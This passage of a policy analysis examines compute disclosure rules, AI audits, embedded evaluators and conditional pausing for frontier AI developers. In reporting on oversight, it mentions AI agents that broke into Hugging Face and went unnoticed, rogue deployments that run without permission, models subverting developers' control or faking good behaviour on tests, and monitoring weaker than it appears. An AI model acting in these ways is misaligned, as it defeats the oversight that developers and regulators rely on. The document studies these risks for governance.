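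Lifland argues that a regulator would need to know how much compute goes into research on better methods in order to slow that research. He grants for the sake of argument that a regulator could stop large training runs without such records, because huge runs are conspicuous. But he says the research would continue in the meantime, creating an overhang of unused improvements that a foreign government could steal. This seems right, though it is an argument for giving the records to an auditor rather than for publishing them. Lifland himself says that publishing them is desirable but less essential.

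### How far to trust the figures

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is good enough to enforce a slowdown. Companies would have more reason to misreport under a strict cap, where doing so could gain them a lead over their rivals, than if they only had to publish their allocation and risk some embarrassment. Larsen and Dean worry that executives might lie, that insiders might conceal things from executives, and that ordinary staff might drift into whatever practices make the numbers look best, without meaning to deceive anyone.

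They argue that additional checks could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. This is their own estimate for a system nobody has yet built, and an error of that size could undo much of a strict cap, though it would hardly matter under a mild one. If the 6% refers to all compute, a company under a 20% cap on capability research could really be using 26%. If, as Gan assumes, the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, its research would go 14% faster than the rule intended. Under a 5% cap, it could be using 11%, and its research would go nearly 50% faster.

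Penalties for false figures would help. Larsen and Dean would first add the disclosure to the safety frameworks that developers already publish under state transparency laws such as California's SB 53, whose first year Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trust but Verify*. Larsen and Dean would then move it to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would investigate their own companies more thoroughly if they were legally responsible for the figures. That may be one of the larger benefits, since a chief executive may not know how much compute goes to safety.

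### Which research counts as safety

All the percentages depend on what counts as safety spending, which nobody has defined well. The best-known example of the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it largely to make AI do what people want. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This alignment research was also a large step towards a commercial product.

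Research that advances both safety and capability would count as capability research under Larsen and Dean's broad definition. They think the exact boundary matters little, provided a company can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the capability category. This approach makes sense for limiting capability research, but it is a poor way to measure a company's safety effort, because a lab that did a lot of useful mixed research could appear to be neglecting safety altogether. The lab might then move its researchers to less useful projects that counted as safety research.

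A looser definition that counted mixed work as safety would instead let companies overstate their safety spending. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore train a stronger model, report better safety scores and describe part of the cost as safety research.

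Tax policy offers some evidence that firms relabel spending when doing so saves them money. China gave substantial tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research spending that firms reported. Real research also increased. A legal minimum for safety research would create a similar threshold, and companies could probably relabel capability research as safety research more easily than the Chinese firms could relabel office expenses as research. Disclosure without a minimum would give companies less reason to relabel, but reporting a higher number would still help their reputations.

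Three categories might work better than two: work that mainly improves capabilities, work that mainly improves safety, and work that clearly does both. A company could still argue about where a project belonged, but readers would see how much of the total was in dispute.

### What the bills would reveal

Several disclosure proposals are before Congress, but none closely resembles Larsen and Dean's. On September 24, 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford put forward a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce against certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, which Senator Britt's office released, the same four senators compared the reports that accompany new models to nutrition labels and asked companies to keep publishing what they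 learn about security and user safety. Judging by the letter, their bill is more likely to reveal how models behave than how companies divide their budgets.

In the House, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the same commission set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. Don Beyer, its lead Democratic sponsor, described it as a middle way between European regulation and "the Wild West". Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that companies had been asking Congress for a single federal standard in place of several state ones. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the rules would cover the computing power used to train and run a model. Because that figure is for a finished product, it might leave out the experiments that take up most of a company's research compute.

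Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is more interested in how AI companies do their research. Its October framework would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI had already set out detailed filing requirements in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). These would apply to developers that have started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. The developers would file confidential quarterly reports, modeled on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the role of AI in their research changed materially between reports, they would have four business days to disclose the change.

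The filings would give the share of compute used for work that AI systems do by themselves in each of four kinds of research. They would also state how much of that work people review, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only to supplement figures that an auditor can check. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and protect companies that correct honest mistakes.

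This plan uses money only to set the threshold for coverage. If companies report autonomous safety work as a share of all their compute, the government could compare it with autonomous capability work. If they report it as a share of the compute for safety research, the government would learn how automated that research was, but not how much of it there was. Either way, the figures would omit research that people direct themselves.

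A fourth proposal, the AUDIT AI Act, would have the SEC write rules on how companies disclose their AI investments. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in November. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) reports that public companies outside finance would have to identify the joint ventures, leases and guarantees that pay for their AI infrastructure. The sponsors want to protect investors from hidden debt, and a company could comply without mentioning safety research.

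| Proposal | What it would show about spending | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's procedure | Compute for capability research, other research, customers and safeguards | Everyone |
| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill | Probably little | Probably the public |
| House transparency bill | Compute used to train and run a model | The public |
| ARI's August blueprint | Compute for research that AI does by itself | The government, with public summaries for safety and oversight work |
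| AUDIT AI Act | How companies finance data centres and other infrastructure | Investors and the public |

California's SB 27 comes closest to Larsen and Dean's idea because it would require developers to file compute reports, though independent checks would come later. IFP also wants more information about automated research, and proposes that companies publish it voluntarily while Congress works on legislation.

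### Whether publication changes what companies do

The best evidence comes from other industries, and some of it is encouraging. After 2010, US law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up those records on a government website, so the law mostly changed who was likely to notice them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that owners gave up some productivity for safety. Share prices and mutual funds reacted in ways that suggested investors had started to pay attention.

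Water companies responded even more strongly. From the late 1990s, US suppliers had to report to their customers each year on contaminants and violations of drinking water standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The rule led the larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, to reduce their violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most of those customers couldn't switch to another supplier, so the pressure presumably came from complaints, local politics or embarrassment.

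Both cases support Larsen and Dean's view that a number may do more in a financial report than on a website. But those disclosures covered miners' injuries and contaminated water, which are outcomes nearly everyone wants to reduce, while safety spending is an input. A company that doubled its safety spending might be taking more care, but it might also have built something more dangerous or be wasting money. Investors may not even want safety spending to rise. A shareholder who saw that 64% of compute went to capability research and only 19% to customers might well ask for more compute to go to customers, which would slow research a little, but would be unlikely to ask for more to go to safety.

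Employees are probably a more promising audience. More than 1,200 of them signed the July letter on pacing, and AI companies compete hard for researchers. But OpenAI's broken pledge shows that employees, like everyone else, lacked timely information. The public learned that the safety team was short of chips only after its leaders had resigned, ten months after the promise. With a report every two weeks, outsiders could have seen the shortage within a month or so, though OpenAI might still not have supplied the chips.

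Disclosure could also lower safety spending, because a company that learned its main rival was spending almost nothing on safety might feel obliged to cut its own spending to keep up. Partly for this reason, campaigners tend to see disclosure as insufficient by itself. ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

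### Trade secrets

Competitors could learn a good deal from a series of published shares. If a company's research compute jumped for two months while its customer compute stayed level, they might guess that it was training a large new model and roughly when it would finish. The conversion ratios could show how well the company's software runs on a particular chip. The underlying log would be far more sensitive because it would list the code and data behind every experiment, which a thief could use as a guide to the company's research. An auditor who held copies of several companies' logs would need very good security.

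ARI deals with this by keeping most filings confidential and exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The government would publish only combined figures for the industry and the summaries on safety and oversight. This would protect the companies but remove most of the pressure from employees, investors and the public, and the rule would depend on officials being willing to act on what they read. Quarterly averages published a few months late would be a reasonable compromise. They would obscure the timing of individual training runs but still show whether safety's share of spending was rising or falling.

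But percentages would not be enough, because a company's research compute can grow quickly while its share stays the same. To show whether development was slowing, companies would also have to publish the total, which is one of the numbers they guard most closely.

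## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

An auditor can examine what a company won't publish, such as its total research compute, its unreleased models and the logs of what those models have done. Auditing is therefore the obvious compromise between secrecy and disclosure, and waiting periods and compute caps would also depend on it. But the public has to trust the auditor, and frontier AI has very few auditors, most of whom work at a company's invitation.

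### The steps of an audit

An auditor compares a company against a standard. Financial auditors use published accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent, so they mostly use promises the company wrote for itself. The US government has a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but the White House has no plans to publish it and has shared the details only with a select group of companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

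The auditor also needs a scope, which can cover the model, the safeguards around it or the company's practices. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's models would have learned how good they were at hacking, and one who examined the safeguards would have looked for ways out of the sandbox. Only an auditor who examined the company's practices would have checked whether anyone was reading the logs.

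How much an auditor can find out depends on access. An outsider with an ordinary account can only send a model requests and read its answers. With more access, the auditor can test a version without guardrails, read internal reports, search logs or question staff. Inspecting the training process requires the most access, and it may be the only way to learn whether a model behaves well in general or has just learned to do well on the tests.

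An audit's finding can be a simple pass, but on an uncertain question it is more often a judgement with a stated degree of confidence. It may go to the company alone, to a regulator, or to the public after the company has removed its secrets. A bad finding might lead to a repair, a fine or embarrassing press coverage, and anyone with the power to block the model might do so. Sometimes the company just revises its argument. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, it published both its original review and an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

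### Testing a model, checking compliance and judging risk

People use "audit" for three jobs that answer different questions.

| Job | Question | Standard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can this model do, and what will it do? | A benchmark or a list of dangerous abilities | How the company uses the model |
| Checking compliance | Did the company do what it said it would? | The company's own framework | Dangers the framework doesn't mention |
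| Judging overall risk | How likely is this company's AI to cause a catastrophe? | None that everyone accepts | Anything the evaluator didn't think of |

The US government's testing centre mostly tests what models can do. According to The Next Web, the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers never released. Developers often submit versions with reduced safety guardrails so that evaluators can see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Evaluators learn a lot about a model's abilities from these tests, but little about whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved.

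A compliance check is the closest of the three to ordinary auditing, because the company's records are usually enough to determine whether it kept its promises. However, a company that expects an annual audit may promise less so that it can pass. Suppose one company promises to test its models every month and misses a month, while another promises to test them "as appropriate" and does so twice a year. The first company fails its audit and the second passes, although the first did far more testing.

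METR attempted the third job in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents working inside those companies might start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without the company's knowledge or permission. A single test could hardly answer that question, so METR combined several kinds of evidence. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes these, including benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and real incidents. METR plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its user's limits and how deceptive it had been. METR now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than testing each model at release. This makes sense if a model can do harm while its developer is still using it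 internally, as OpenAI's prototype did in July.

### What the law requires

State laws already oblige the largest developers to publish their safety plans, but most don't require anyone else to check them.

| Law or proposal | Outside check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | January 2028 |
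| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Evaluation of catastrophic risk every four months | Not law |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | August 2026 |

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it, including the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing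 the bill.

In their November study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify". California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and government bodies then check those disclosures. This makes sense while nobody knows which practices work, because it produces evidence for later laws without locking in bad practices. But verification is harder to arrange than trust, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its whole system of evaluation. The state still has to decide how to sort incident reports and how detailed the frameworks should be, since an auditor can check almost nothing in a vague one.

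New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much the same model but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

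An Illinois developer's framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the dangers of using models internally, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. It must also send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publish a redacted version, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). These provisions are useful because a dishonest audit would leave a written record, but the law lets the company choose its auditor.

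Two California bills deal more directly with auditors. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with the state, let people report misconduct by them, and stop them from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers of certified models.

The Massachusetts proposal is more demanding than the Illinois law. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks from their models, which is much harder than checking whether a company follows its own framework. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over the bill. Anthropic is presumably the one in favour, since Amodei wants governments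 to require outside evaluators at every frontier company.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't require an outside audit, but companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to use independent evaluators unless the model closely resembles one known to be safe, or they look for qualified evaluators and find none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

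### Embedded evaluators

An audit once a year, or even every four months, can miss a lot when a company finishes several models between audits. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In Amodei's September essay, embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He considers embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

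His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is helpful, but it makes evaluators inside AI companies seem more powerful than they are. Bank supervisors have a legal right to examine the bank's records and can order changes, and the bank can't remove them. Even so, they miss things. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion.

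Anthropic started with six people from METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that they had begun to receive employee-like access. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic having a veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

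Other companies had by then made a weaker promise. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers that companies should set up:

- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
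- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The arrangement resembles how large companies organise their financial controls, and the board committee is a sensible addition because a finding that reaches only the safety team can easily lead to no action. But the accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) gave a similar summary of its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

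Companies can all claim to keep such a promise and still differ widely in what they do, as OpenAI's first embedded assessments show. On September 12, Altman pledged to match Anthropic and give outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI then announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge.

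| Host | Evaluator | Length | What the evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Ongoing | Broad, with employee-like access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people | Four months | Whether models try to subvert the company's control of them |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the company could spot it in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, judging how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is useful to check because any assurance based on poor tests is also poor.

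In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but omits Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine, and has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the team might be unable to reach a definite answer. A company gives up very little by granting this right, and without it readers might assume that evaluators who found no problems had been able to examine everything.

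### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative audit so far is probably one that METR did before it had any embedded staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to it. Three METR staff examined the report's coverage of misaligned models and published their verdict in October.

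Anthropic's argument about misalignment has several steps. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that it has overlooked a severe and pervasive kind. If it has, it thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Some of these steps are less certain than the conclusion. For instance, based on its training processes alone, Anthropic finds it only "somewhat unlikely" that they produced pervasive misalignment without anyone noticing. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

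In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

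This is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests. If a company's models are safe because they are weak, that reason for considering them safe stops holding as they improve, and Anthropic's were improving fast. Anthropic would have passed in July under a law that required only that current risk be acceptable, without anyone being warned that the assurance was temporary.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to take the company's account of its own experiments largely on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method.

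The public version of the risk report leaves out some examples that METR saw. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

METR's team had much deeper access to the company for its November study of Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic heavily redacted the study. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

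### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the first criterion and has traditionally taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture's independence is more doubtful because of the large business partnership it announced with Anthropic in December 2025, which included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

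Social ties between evaluators and AI companies matter as well as financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

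The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement if METR became too troublesome, and METR would then lose the access its work depends on. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. In its October review, METR told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The November finding about Anthropic's pace was also awkward for the company, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported it alongside Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. News that a company's models are improving unusually fast may not hurt it much with customers or investors, though.

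A company can also influence an audit by choosing who does it. Auditor shopping means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable report. Suppose that a company's practices are poor, that each auditor independently has a probability *p* of approving them anyway, and that the company can sound out *n* auditors before hiring one. The chance that it finds a lenient one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

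If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of giving a company a clean report, a company that can consult five before hiring one has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will. This can happen even if every auditor is honest, since some will be less thorough or more trusting than others. The problem gets worse over time as strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones.

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central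 fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the readings, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

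The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the pay or the repeated readings. Repeating even a few readings strongly deters falsification. If engineers repeat a random fifth of the readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of those ten checked.

Illinois's audit rule looks more like the old system than the new one, because the company hires the auditor. The legislature could change that without altering the rest of the rule by charging large developers a fee and having a state office assign auditors from an approved list. Anthropic and OpenAI could set up a similar system voluntarily if they agreed on a list of auditors and let someone else draw the names.

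But the experiment had an advantage over AI auditing, because a second engineer with the same instrument should get roughly the same reading from a chimney. Two honest experts can read Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment and reach different conclusions, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either was biased. Random checks would work much better on factual matters, such as whether a safety test took place on the date in the company's records.

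### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Random assignment also needs a reasonably long list of auditors. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has collaborated with OpenAI on several earlier studies of how models scheme. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer might leave nobody qualified to audit it. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more people, but few of their staff would know how a model might fake good behaviour during a test.

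Evaluating frontier developers regularly wouldn't require an enormous number of people. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks. The Massachusetts proposal would require an evaluation every four months. If each took as long as METR's study, evaluating five developers would take 165 weeks of team work a year, or a little over three teams working year-round. With six people per team, that is about 20 specialists. Supervising all five developers as closely as the US government supervised JPMorgan in 2012 would take more than 300 people.

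AI companies compete with independent evaluators for the same people and can pay them more. By the time the Carnegie study appeared, for example, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, although another writer had gone to the California office that receives incident reports. The federal testing centre chose Collin Burns, who left Anthropic to lead it, but the White House pushed him out after four days. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which make it harder for an evaluator to be lenient towards a prospective employer. The rules also make evaluation less attractive to people who might later want to work for an AI company.

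More auditors wouldn't solve the lack of standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to justify the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She says there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. She also says most of the companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute.

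She proposes that outside evaluators work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and publishing as much evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's better practices, which they can't easily share in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than employees do from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Publication would also help people judge the evaluators, since an auditor that favors the company can conceal its bias more easily in a brief verdict than in a detailed account of its methods.

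The obstacle is trade secrecy, as METR found in November. A government could require companies to share confidential evidence with each other, but the leading companies would lose part of their advantage. It could also have several rival auditors examine the same evidence and publish separate conclusions, so the public could at least see whether the auditors agreed.

Auditors don't need a theory of misalignment to count chips, confirm that a restricted model did no research during its waiting period, or find out how long a serious alert went unread. These checks cover most of what a regulator would need to know to enforce a speed limit.

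## Rules that halt development only when a safety test is failed

An audit can find something alarming without requiring the developer to stop. A safety gate requires a developer that fails a safety test to pause development until it passes, however long that takes. A company that keeps passing loses only the time and money it spends on testing, which is much less than it would lose under a moratorium.

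### From a failed test to a restart

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how such a rule might operate across the whole industry. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
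3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

Besides halting development, developers would restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether the research itself should stop. If it continued, the halt could create an overhang, as a general pause could. They also leave open how alike two models must be to count as similar, which could determine whether one failure stops a single company or the whole industry.

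They also do not say how badly a model must do to fail. Suppose that 5 in every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, it will stop 14 of every 100 models, and nearly 10 of those 14 will be safe. Making the test harder to fail would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. Alaga and Schuett want halts to be rare because halts are so intrusive, but once one begins, they might require the model to pass a harder and more varied set of tests before work resumes.

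They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who enforces the halt | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
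| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett wanted a legal requirement eventually, but found the shared auditor particularly promising because companies might accept it. An auditor could also tell the other companies about a failed test, which lowers the risk that competitors break antitrust law by agreeing with one another to stop work. Companies might still abuse the scheme by exaggerating a danger to hold back rivals or catch up with them.

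### Waiting for evidence

One argument for a gate over an unconditional pause is that development continues until a model fails, so safety researchers have stronger models to study when it stops. A gate also doesn't require anyone to stop what they are doing today, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a company shouldn't continue developing a model that has proved dangerous. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. A halt triggered by failed tests might also last longer than an unconditional one, because the failures could make governments more willing to keep it in place.

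An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game than a conditional one, and it doesn't depend on a test catching the danger. Supporters of conditional pauses can answer the last point by setting the trigger well below the real danger. For example, a rule could halt work once a model managed some of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, long before it managed them all. But today's models may already have crossed a trigger set that low, as Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A law with such a threshold would pause development at once and would differ from a moratorium mainly in how the pause ended.

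### A legal ceiling on risk

Most tests examine one model at a time. The AI Futures Project wants the law to eventually limit the risk from everything a company does, including its internal use of unreleased models. Several outside assessors would each estimate the chance that the company's operations cause an existential catastrophe during a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. No company's average could exceed the legal maximum.

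A company over the limit could slow down, withdraw a model that had tried to pass its own goals on to its successor, pay for more monitoring, or switch to a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. Unlike the limit, a cap on research compute rewards none of the last three. The limit would also let a company go faster when it had good evidence of safety.

The group's example starts from the 75% risk that Gan borrowed for his model: the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed through the 18 months between automated coding and AI that beats top experts. The group supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If each of *n* companies runs a monthly risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *t* months is

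$$1-(1-r)^{nt}.$$

If three companies each carry a risk of 1% a month, the total risk reaches 40% in about 17 months. The full-speed figure of 75% corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% a month for each company.

A monthly limit doesn't cap the total, however, as the same formula shows for companies that stay exactly at 1%:

| Months at the ceiling | Total risk, three companies | Total risk, six companies |
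|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 52% |
| 17 | 40% | 64% |
| 28 | 57% | 82% |

If the rule slowed development enough to stretch the 18 months to 28, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. It would also have to fall whenever another company reached the frontier. The early months might carry less risk than the later ones, in which case the AI Futures Project would allow a ceiling above 1%, since most months would stay below it.

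Even a 1% risk is extremely lax by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project itself compares it with the limit set by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over a month, 1% is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the AI catastrophe would be humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. The group concedes that 1% is enormously high, but thinks companies might find even that very hard to achieve during such rapid change.

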